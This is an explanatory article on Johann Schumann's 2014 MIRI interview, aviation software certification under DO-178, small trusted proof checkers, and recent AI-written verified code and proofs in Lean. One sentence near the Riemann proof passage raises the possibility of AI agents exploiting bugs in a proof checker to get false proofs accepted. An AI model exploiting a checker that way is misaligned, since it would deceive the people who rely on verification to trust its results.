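# Johann Schumann's 2014 MIRI interview on high-assurance software and AI

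## The interview and how aircraft software is certified

On 24 May 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a short interview with Johann Schumann, a specialist in software verification at NASA's Ames Research Center. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of future artificial intelligence. The interview was about high-assurance systems, which need strong evidence that they behave correctly before they are used, because their failure could kill people or do grave damage. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, asked three questions, and Schumann answered with examples from aircraft, trains and cars.

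Schumann came to the subject from automated theorem proving, which uses computer programs to find mathematical proofs. According to the biography in MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, he wrote his 1991 doctoral thesis on high-performance parallel theorem provers. In 2000 he obtained his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, from the Technische Universität München for work on using theorem provers in software engineering. At Ames he worked in the Robust Software Engineering group as an employee of the contractor SGT, Inc.

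Muehlhauser first asked about *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Theorem Provers in Software Certification* by Denney, Fischer and Schumann (2005), which describes a way to certify computer-generated aerospace code. Certification means showing an authority, with evidence it can examine, that a system meets a required level of safety. Muehlhauser wanted to know why it was acceptable for some parts of the researchers' system to be labelled "untrusted". He also asked about formal methods, which describe software in mathematical logic and prove things about it. He wanted to know how much safer they make a system than ordinary engineering with extensive testing does, and whether anyone had measured the difference. Finally, he asked how well such methods would eventually handle harder properties, such as collision avoidance for trains, planes and cars, or "Asimovian" properties, named after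 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people.

Neither Muehlhauser nor Schumann mentions DO-178, the main standard for approving software in civil aircraft, or discusses systems that learn from data. Schumann's biography lists "adaptive systems" among his research interests, but his answers don't mention them. Muehlhauser didn't ask about machines more capable than people, although they were MIRI's chief concern, and the closest Schumann came to the subject was a closing joke about an Airbus whose engines would not shut down after landing. Schumann's views on certifying learning systems come from other papers. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cites him on why such systems fit DO-178 badly.

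### Why MIRI asked

MIRI gave no reason for choosing Schumann, but the choice fits Muehlhauser's interests over the preceding year. In August 2013, in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, he summarised what he called one common view of AI reliability. On this view, black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, gives some confidence in the system. If people can also inspect how it works, they can use further methods, including formal verification, which means proving that the system meets a specification (a precise statement of what it must or must not do). An AI that reasons from written logical statements is well suited to this, but a neural network is not, because its behaviour is spread across numerical weights that mean little to a reader.

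To Muehlhauser, this view suggested that people who want safe AI should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in making opaque methods more transparent. But he questioned whether the view holds for large systems. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, but he asked whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each.

On 21 January 2014 Muehlhauser talked strategy with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The record from MIRI (2014) is a summary and paraphrase, so the wording may not be either man's. Muehlhauser imagined an AI built like seL4, a microkernel (the innermost layer of an operating system) that Gerwin Klein and colleagues had formally verified, and on top of which people run ordinary, unverified drivers. A relatively small, rigorously verified core would make the AI's decisions, while vision,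 motor control and even complicated planning modules would use whatever methods worked. He thought that in a couple of decades the core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4.

Steinhardt shared some of his optimism about program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications. But he thought that researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program satisfies a formal requirement, and that finding formal requirements that match what people intuitively want was much harder, with few people trying. Muehlhauser himself acknowledged that a verified core would not settle what values the AI should have.

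Schumann had helped to build a system roughly like the one Muehlhauser had in mind, in which only the small parts had to be right. He was one of several such experts MIRI interviewed, including one of the researchers behind seL4. Thirteen days earlier, in MIRI's *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014), Muehlhauser had asked whether highly complex systems must be designed for safety or security "from the ground up".

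### Levels set by the severity of failure

Aviation had by then spent three decades working out what counts as enough evidence to certify software. Its standard, DO-178, is published by the American body RTCA and first appeared in the early 1980s. The relevant editions here are DO-178B (1992) and DO-178C (2011), which RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* still lists as the current version. The standard is not law; the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the regulations. The FAA document also lets firms with a sound record under DO-178B keep their older processes for new projects if they meet certain conditions.

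The FAA certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as flight control or fuel management, and ask what would happen if each one stopped, malfunctioned or did something unintended. The worst consequence determines the software's level, from A down to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must satisfy. The objectives specify what developers must achieve but not how. At each level, developers must meet some objectives "with independence", which means that someone who did not write the software must also check it.

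The table takes its DO-178B counts from Rushby and its DO-178C counts from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight-hour | Objectives, DO-178B | Objectives, DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: no continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
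| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one failure in a billion hours, comes from a simple calculation. If an aircraft type has 100 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10⁷ hours in total. If each plane has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions per plane. To expect none of them to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each must be rarer than about one in 10⁹ hours. Modern fleets are larger and fly more, but regulators have kept the number as an aid to engineering judgement.

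### Traceability and coverage

Developers following DO-178 write requirements, refine them in stages, and must be able to trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. The tests must be based on the requirements, because a tester who started from the code would tend to treat its output as correct and would never notice a requirement that nobody had implemented.

Requirements-based tests can miss code that no requirement covers, so engineers also measure how much of the program the tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how the required coverage rises with the software level. For levels A to C, every statement in the program must run at least once. For levels A and B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A alone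 adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. MC/DC is the only objective in DO-178B that separates level A from level B.

The tutorial's example is the decision "A or B", which might stand for a warning that sounds when either of two sensors trips. Three tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | Warning |
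|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | sounds |
| 2 | false | true | sounds |
| 3 | false | false | silent |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters independently. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B. A looser rule might require only that each condition and the decision as a whole take both values at some point. Two tests would satisfy it, one with both sensors tripped and one with neither. Code with "and" mistakenly typed in place of "or" would pass both of these tests but fail test 1.

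For a decision with *n* inputs, MC/DC requires at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, the MC/DC minimum is 37 tests, but testing every combination would require about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions this large are rare. Among roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of airborne equipment from 1995, most had a single condition and only two had 36 or more.

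Rushby thinks MC/DC has purposes beyond thorough testing. Tests written from requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code, so MC/DC forces developers to write detailed requirements. It also exposes code that no test can reach. DO-178B does not spell out these purposes, so a firm that proposed a substitute for MC/DC might keep the thorough testing but lose the other benefits.

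### Tools and proofs

Much of this work relies on software that could itself be wrong. A faulty compiler can introduce errors when it turns source code into machine instructions, and a faulty analysis tool can overlook errors. Developers must therefore sometimes qualify a tool, which means producing evidence about the tool itself. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide by AdaCore, which makes compilers and verification tools, says that a tool needs qualification when it automates, reduces or eliminates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Of the five grades of qualification, the least strict covers tools that might fail to detect an error but cannot introduce one, and the strictest covers tools that could insert an error into level A software. A tool is qualified only for a particular project, so a vendor can only sell it as "qualifiable".

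Few firms qualify a compiler, because it takes too much effort. They test the compiled program instead, which for a long time left little room for mathematical proof. DO-178B permitted formal methods as an alternative, but its guidance on verification often used the word "test", and firms that proved something about their code found it hard to avoid testing it as well. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets firms replace many tests with formal analysis, provided the analysis is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it is false. Firms must still test the software on its actual hardware.

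Airbus had already worked this way with the authorities' consent, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), by Moy, Ledinot and three co-authors, one of them from Airbus. In what Airbus calls unit proof, an engineer writes the low-level requirements of a piece of code as logical conditions on its inputs and outputs, then writes the code in C and gives both to a tool that tries to prove that the code meets the requirements. Unit proof replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. The paper reports that it took less effort overall than testing each unit, largely because it made maintenance easier. The reduced effort matters because verification on some projects in the industry costs up to seven times as much as the rest of development.

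A proof runs no code, so structural coverage doesn't apply to it, and DO-333 requires other checks instead. Engineers must justify every assumption behind the proof, show that the requirements give an output for every input, confirm that data flows only where the design intended, and review the program for leftover code. A proof covers a given requirement completely, but no formal method can find every missing requirement.

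### Judging the process or judging the product

Evidence for certification can concern the software itself, such as a test result or a proof, or how people made it, such as their plans, reviews and coding standards. DO-178 requires both. MC/DC is measured on the code, while a large share of the other objectives cover how a team plans, documents and controls its work.

Does this produce safe software? By 2011, Rushby notes, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software played a part, came in 2018 and 2019.) He was less sure why the record was so good. The tolerable failure rates are probabilities, whereas the objectives are all about correctness, and developers of more critical software simply satisfy more of them. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour.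 Drawing on earlier work by other reliability researchers, Rushby proposes that the evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect sets the last term to 1, so the failure rate depends entirely on the chance of imperfection. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would then require a chance of imperfection of about one in a billion, and Rushby does not believe that DO-178B delivers anything close to that. Several incidents suggested to him that recent software fails at a rate nearer 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Developers also test whole aircraft heavily without claiming credit for it under the standard, which could plausibly bring the last term down to 10⁻³. That leaves a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000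 for level A software. These are rough estimates, but they imply that some of the safety comes from outside the standard, through experienced firms, slow-changing designs and careful investigation of every accident. Rushby thought outsourcing was weakening some of these safeguards, and he wanted certifiers to focus more on requirements, specifications and code and less on the process of producing them.

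Denney and colleagues had already taken what they call a product-oriented approach to certifying code written by other programs. They leave the code generator unqualified and produce a separate safety proof for each program it generates. The usual approach, which they class as process-oriented, is to qualify the generator itself. Their approach fits the rule that a tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output. Whatever does the checking then has to be proven trustworthy instead of the generator.

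## How a small trusted checker can vouch for large untrusted programs

Schumann told Muehlhauser in the 2014 MIRI interview that a checker can be much simpler than the program whose results it checks. A code generator or theorem prover has tens of thousands of lines of code, which he considered too many to verify with the technology of the time. He compared the problem to finding the prime factors of a large number. A program that finds them is complicated and hard to verify, but anyone can check its answer by multiplying. The factoring program can therefore stay unverified, as long as a small verified checker tests every answer it gives.

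Someone who factors 8051 by dividing it by each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication, and the difference in effort grows rapidly as numbers get longer. If a bug makes the factoring program return 83 × 87, the checker rejects the answer. If the program crashes, the checker can't supply the answer, but nobody relies on a wrong one.

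The checker must also test that each factor is prime. If it only multiplied, it would accept 1 and 8051 as the prime factors of 8051, although neither is prime. Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime too, so Schumann's point still holds. But somebody has to notice when that test is missing, because a checker establishes only the property it was built to test.

### From specification to certificate

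Denney and colleagues built their system on two existing program generators. AutoBayes writes programs for statistical data analysis. AutoFilter writes programs that estimate the state of something, such as a spacecraft's orientation, from sensor readings. A user describes the problem at a high level, and the generator fills in templates of general algorithms that suit it. The path to a certificate then has five steps:

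1. The generator writes the program and adds annotations, which are logical statements about what is true at particular points in it. The annotations come from the same templates as the code.
2. A verification condition generator works backwards through the annotated program, applying the rules of a safety policy. It produces obligations, which are logical formulas that are provable if and only if the program is safe.
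3. A simplifier rewrites the obligations into easier ones.
4. An automated theorem prover tries to prove each obligation, with the help of a "domain theory", a set of axioms about such things as arithmetic, arrays and matrices.
5. A proof checker checks the proofs, which then serve as the certificate.

The researchers wrote five safety policies, each covering one property. Two apply to any program. The first requires that it never read or write outside the bounds of an array, and the second that it give every variable a value before using it. The other three apply to particular kinds of program. One requires the program to use every sensor reading it receives, another requires certain matrices to be symmetric, and the last requires certain lists of numbers to add up to one.

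### A worked example

The paper illustrates the "initialised before use" policy with a pair of nested loops that subtract one 6 × 6 matrix from another. In simplified form:

```
for i from 0 to 5
    for j from 0 to 5
        tmp2[i][j] = id[i][j] - tmp1[i][j]
```

To keep track of which elements have values, the policy pairs each array with a shadow array that marks every element as initialised or not. The last line reads one element of *id* and one of *tmp1*, so both must already have values. It also writes an element of *tmp2*, which counts as initialised from then on. The obligation for this line has four parts:

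| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Known from earlier code | Every element of *id* and *tmp1* has a value |
| Loop invariants | *tmp2* has values in all rows before row *i*, and in row *i* before column *j* |
| Loop bounds | *i* and *j* are between 0 and 5 |
| To be proved | *id*[*i*][*j*] and *tmp1*[*i*][*j*] have values |

The proof is easy. Every element with indices from 0 to 5 has a value, and *i* and *j* are in that range, so these two elements have values.

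This proof doesn't use the loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time round a loop. They matter afterwards, because when the outer loop ends, *i* is 6 and the loop's invariant covers all 36 elements of *tmp2*, which later lines may need to read. Facts that a proof doesn't need are harmless at best, and at worst they overwhelm the prover and keep it from finding a proof.

Mistakes in the generator, such as false annotations, can prevent a good program from being certified but cannot get a bad one certified. The condition generator also produces obligations to show that each invariant holds when its loop starts and that every pass preserves it. If an invariant is false, at least one of these obligations is unprovable, and the program gets no certificate.

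### What people must still trust

Muehlhauser asked why both the synthesis system (the program generator) and the problem specification were untrusted. Schumann explained only why the synthesis system was. According to the paper, the specification can be untrusted because the system proves separate safety properties and does not try to prove that the program does what its users wanted. If an engineer specifies the wrong calculation for a spacecraft, a certificate that the program never reads a variable without a value can still be true, but it gives no protection against the engineer's error, and the program may steer the spacecraft badly.

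According to the paper, three parts must be correct: the safety policy, the condition generator and the proof checker. The researchers kept the condition generator simple enough for a person to verify by reading it. It does no optimisation, so the proof obligations it produces are bulky and need a simplifier. In the interview, Schumann added a fourth part, the domain theory, which has 44 fixed axioms plus others that the system generates for each task. A single false axiom could allow a proof of something untrue. He called the policy and the domain theory the practical bottleneck, because long logical formulas usually contain mistakes.

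The simplifier must also be trusted to some extent, because a bad rewrite rule could turn an unprovable obligation into "true". Its most aggressive version has 61 simplification rules. Replacing formula T with formula S is safe if S implies T, even if the two are not equivalent, and a theorem prover can check that implication for each step. For example, one rule replaces the obligation to show that the matrix A + BCBᵀ is symmetric with the obligation to show that A and C both are. If they are, the whole expression is too, but it can also be symmetric when they are not. The rule may therefore replace a true obligation with a false one, in which case the certificate is lost, but it never replaces a false obligation with a true one. Denney and colleagues say that people can inspect the rules and even prove them correct one by one, but do not report having done so.

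The proof does not cover the compiler. The condition generator reads the synthesis system's internal version of the program, which other software then translates into a language such as C and then into machine instructions. An error in either translation could break a property that the prover had established. The paper suggests closing part of this gap with a certifying compiler, which produces evidence that its own output is still safe.

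### Many proofs, fewer certificates

The researchers tested the approach on four generated programs of 431 to 1,157 lines. One came from the attitude control system of NASA's Deep Space One probe and another from a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking at the International Space Station. The other two analysed Hubble images of planetary nebulae. Not every policy applied to every program, so pairing programs with policies gave 13 certification tasks, which produced 366 obligations. The researchers prepared seven versions of these obligations with different amounts of simplification, giving each prover more than 25,000 proof tasks with a limit of 60 seconds per task.

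Without preprocessing, the provers solved only about two-thirds of the tasks. The type of property made a large difference. Most provers handled over 95% of the array-bounds obligations, but the results for initialisation obligations ranged from 7% to 78%, depending on the prover and its settings. After full simplification, most provers solved nearly everything, and E-Setheo proved every valid obligation.

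Two obligations were invalid because they came from a policy that a program must use all its inputs, and the original specifications for the Deep Space One and docking programs left some inputs unused. No sound prover could have proved these obligations, so the researchers left them out of the scores. The engineers may have had good reasons for ignoring those inputs, but the method correctly detected that the programs broke the policy.

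A prover can prove a high share of obligations and still certify few programs, because a certificate requires a proof of every obligation in the task. After full simplification, the Deep Space One program had 74 obligations for initialisation. If a prover had an independent 99% chance of proving each one, it would prove all 74 only about 48% of the time (0.99⁷⁴ ≈ 0.48). Splitting a large obligation into many small ones, most of them trivial, can also inflate the share. When Denney and colleagues counted completed certification tasks instead, the scores fell because the few hard obligations were scattered across the tasks.

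Proof checking went less well, although the whole design depends on it. Many provers did not record their proofs in enough detail, and hardly any dedicated checkers existed. The researchers used Ivy, which combines an old prover, Otter, with a formally verified checker. Ivy succeeded on 100% of the fully simplified obligations for array bounds, 89.2% for initialisation and 65.0% for input use. Its input to Otter did not distinguish the axioms from the goal, which made proofs harder to find. E-Setheo produced a complete set of proofs, but no such checker verified them.

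In a 2005 follow-up, *Practical Proof Checking for Program Certification*, Sutcliffe, Denney and Fischer got better results. They took 109 of the more difficult obligations and collected 131 proofs of them from two faster provers, E and Spass. Their checker turned each proof step into a small separate problem and gave it to Otter. The longest proof required 3,493 of these checks. The system passed 129 of the 131 proofs. In the other two, Otter could not show that a very large formula implies its own double negation.

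The result is weaker than it looks. The 83 proofs from Spass were only partly checked, because Spass did not record how it had converted the original formulas. Nobody had formally verified Otter, so one unverified prover was checking another's proofs, which Denney and colleagues considered only limited assurance.

### AI as programmer and prover

Language models can now do both untrusted jobs, writing the program and finding the proof. Nobody can verify a language model line by line, but by Schumann's argument nobody needs to. For the trusted part, many researchers use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose kernel, a comparatively small program, checks every proof.

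*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether off-the-shelf models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. When the checker rejected an attempt, the model received the error messages and tried again. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for the Rust language) and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lean because the sets of tasks differed. Dafny and Verus also pass much of the proving to an automated solver and accept its results, so their users must trust a much larger piece of software than Lean's kernel.

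On the simpler job of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *AxDafny* (2026) tested a system that uses the verifier's feedback to repair its programs. The system solved 56.4% of a set of contest-style programming problems, compared with 11.6% for the model GPT-5.5 when it simply wrote an answer. It remained difficult to produce verified programs that also stayed within the contests' resource limits, which the proofs did not cover.

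Whole software projects are harder to write and verify than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 43 projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, and required AI agents to write the code and prove that it met the specifications. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification, because easy specifications can inflate a partial score, a problem Denney and colleagues had found twenty years earlier. In August 2026 the best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones.

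In mathematics, AI systems have produced proofs that a machine checked before any person understood them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Apparently no human had yet understood the proof, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the written paper impossible to read without AI help.

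The Lean kernel checks the proof of the statement written in Lean, which may not be the theorem a paper announces. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. For around 38, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary of that conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily be misled, as with 1 × 8051. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found a similar mismatch between OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow and its Lean version.

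Even so, the checking seems to be very useful. OpenAI has retracted three papers from the same release because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn.

### When the checker is wrong

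Schumann assumed that a small checker would be easy to get right. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura 2026) that the kernel had failed to check one part of a definition, which made it possible to prove anything. The disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, but the disproof went through a week-old version.

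Some people proposed restricting the Lean features that had let the bad definition reach the kernel. De Moura rejected this because those features are untrusted and an attacker could bypass them anyway, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself. Schumann's division between trusted and untrusted parts rests on the same reasoning.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) for making kernels smaller instead. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher using a specialised AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. These came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from proofs that anyone had relied on, but they suggest that a second checker is useful. A proof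 assistant can have both a smaller kernel and a second checker.

Lean's developers have since tried to prove the checker itself correct. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a new checker with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude, an untrusted AI, wrote both the checker and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's original kernel checked the proof. A compiler bug could still undermine con-leche, as it could have undermined the NASA programs, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

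In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could review. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people rushing to check the proof turned to the new checker, con-leche. He also writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

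## What a proof leaves open: specifications, surprises and people

When Muehlhauser asked how much safer formal methods make a system, Schumann said the gain could be substantial, but he called this an intuition and gave no figure. He was surest about simple, well-understood properties, such as never dividing by zero or writing past the end of a memory buffer. Many security failures at the time came from such errors, and existing tools could rule out a lot of them.

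Properties like these are easy to specify, and the same specification works for almost any program. Writing down everything a particular system should do is much harder. Schumann assumed that any reasonably complex software has at least as many bugs in its specification as in its code. He also said that a formula longer than five lines very probably contains a bug. Both are estimates from experience, and he cited no data for either.

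Schumann wanted engineers to combine proof with other methods. A proof that a program never overflows a buffer should reduce testing but not eliminate it. Since nobody can test everything, he also wanted runtime monitoring, which checks a system while it operates and reacts to unforeseen behaviour.

### Errors in specifications

Researchers have since tested something close to Schumann's estimates on AI benchmarks that contain hundreds of short formal specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written Lean specification. AI agents wrote their own specifications from the English, tried to prove them equivalent to the human ones, and had to explain any failure. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted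 every finding. Many of the specifications were too weak, so a wrong program could satisfy them. In 13 other problems, the English could validly be read differently from the specification.

Mathematical benchmarks have similar faults. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five collections of Lean problems and their variants. They found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, though some are the same fault repeated across variants. Some statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of such a statement is valid but worthless. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives zero, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean.

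No lives depended on these specifications, and few people had reviewed them. Specifications that experts have used and corrected for years have done better. One example is HACL\*, a verified cryptography library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that its developers found bugs twice in nine years in the specifications behind its 245,000 lines of verified source code. Cryptography is a favourable case because published standards define exactly what each algorithm must compute. Schumann's estimate seems about right for first drafts but too pessimistic for mature specifications of well-defined tasks.

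Even published standards contain mistakes. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports a misplaced parenthesis in the definition of one operation in SMT-LIB, the common language of many automated solvers. Another definition, read literally, gave different results from a leading solver on 12,867 inputs.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Testing doesn't need a complete formal specification, but it cannot establish the failure rates that aviation demands. Suppose that software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that software failing at rate λ would survive it only 5% of the time:

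e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT ≈ 3

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. If the software fails even once, the testers need more time. The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those the software will receive in service.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives a similar calculation for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

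They also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from debugging progress. In one experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight controller that takes ten inputs a second would need that chance to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the program kept improving at the same pace, reaching that level would take 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

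Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, testers would need 16 days to check a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard that doesn't require this measurement. But he doubts that measuring reliability is practical in every case.

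Testing is still useful alongside proof because a test runs on the real machine and can show that one of the proof's assumptions is false.

### Where the bugs were

Schumann knew of no empirical test of how much safer formal methods make software, and thought an unbiased one would be very hard to carry out. Benjamin Pierce, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had given MIRI a guess for operating systems. He scored a well-engineered but unverified system 1 out of 10 for security, one with proofs of its core mechanisms and random testing of other parts 4, and a fully verified one 8. He withheld the last two points because every proof rests on assumptions, which an attacker might break by heating the processor with a hair dryer.

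Better evidence comes from researchers who have looked for bugs in verified software and recorded where they found them. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

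One of these was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. The researchers found six wrong-code bugs in its unverified front end, which reads the source code, and traced another problem to the formal description of the target processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. They found no wrong-code bugs in the middle section, which optimises programs and which the developers had proved correct, although the other compilers had many of their bugs there. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent testing a new version of CompCert had revealed no wrong-code bugs.

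*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for programs that run across several computers. The researchers spent more than eight months examining three verified research prototypes and found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, where mature unverified systems have many bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server, for example, crashed when a request arrived in several pieces, because its developers had assumed that requests would always arrive whole.

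Three of the 16 were in the verification tools. In one system, if the theorem prover crashed, the tool that called it could report that an incorrect program had passed. The other two were in specifications. The researchers changed seven lines to disable one server's protection against carrying out the same request twice. The server still passed verification because the specification had never required that protection. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider it a bug.

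Verified cryptography has caused a sharper dispute. In February 2026 Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library that he also works on. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi added several of these cases after Bhargavan made his claim.

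AI agents have now built verified software as well. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack in April 2026 on lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Another agent, which didn't know the program had been verified, ran it more than 105 million times on hostile inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. It also found a crash in lean-zip's code for reading archive files, which nobody had written any proofs for.

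| Software | Faults in proved code | In specifications or proofs | In unproved code or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| libcrux and a related library (Kobeissi) | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The zeros are good evidence that proof works where people apply it. They don't give the number Muehlhauser wanted, because none of these researchers had two teams build the same system, one with proofs and one without, and then counted failures in use. The table also counts against Schumann's guess that specifications have at least as many bugs as code. In all four rows, unproved code and tools had more faults than specifications did, although an omission from a specification is harder to notice than a crash.

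The tools that check software need checking too. Csmith also exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Philipp had AI agents write verified checkers, then used those checkers and other tests to find faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker accepted a false proof because it read the number −010 as −8. One solver ignored some of the commands in its input and produced a valid proof for a different problem.

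A fault in a trusted checker can affect every proof that relied on it. After the bug in Lean's kernel came to light in July 2026, Brossard (2026) warned in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that anyone using Lean proofs as evidence for DO-178C would have to recheck them with the repaired version.

### The collision at Überlingen

Muehlhauser's last question was about larger properties, such as avoiding collisions. Schumann first mentioned two successes. Engineers used the B method, which turns a mathematical specification into code step by step, for the automatic trains on Line 14 of the Paris Metro. Airbus uses abstract interpretation, which approximates the values a program can compute so that one analysis covers all its possible runs. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports "considerable disagreement" about whether verification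 is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects.

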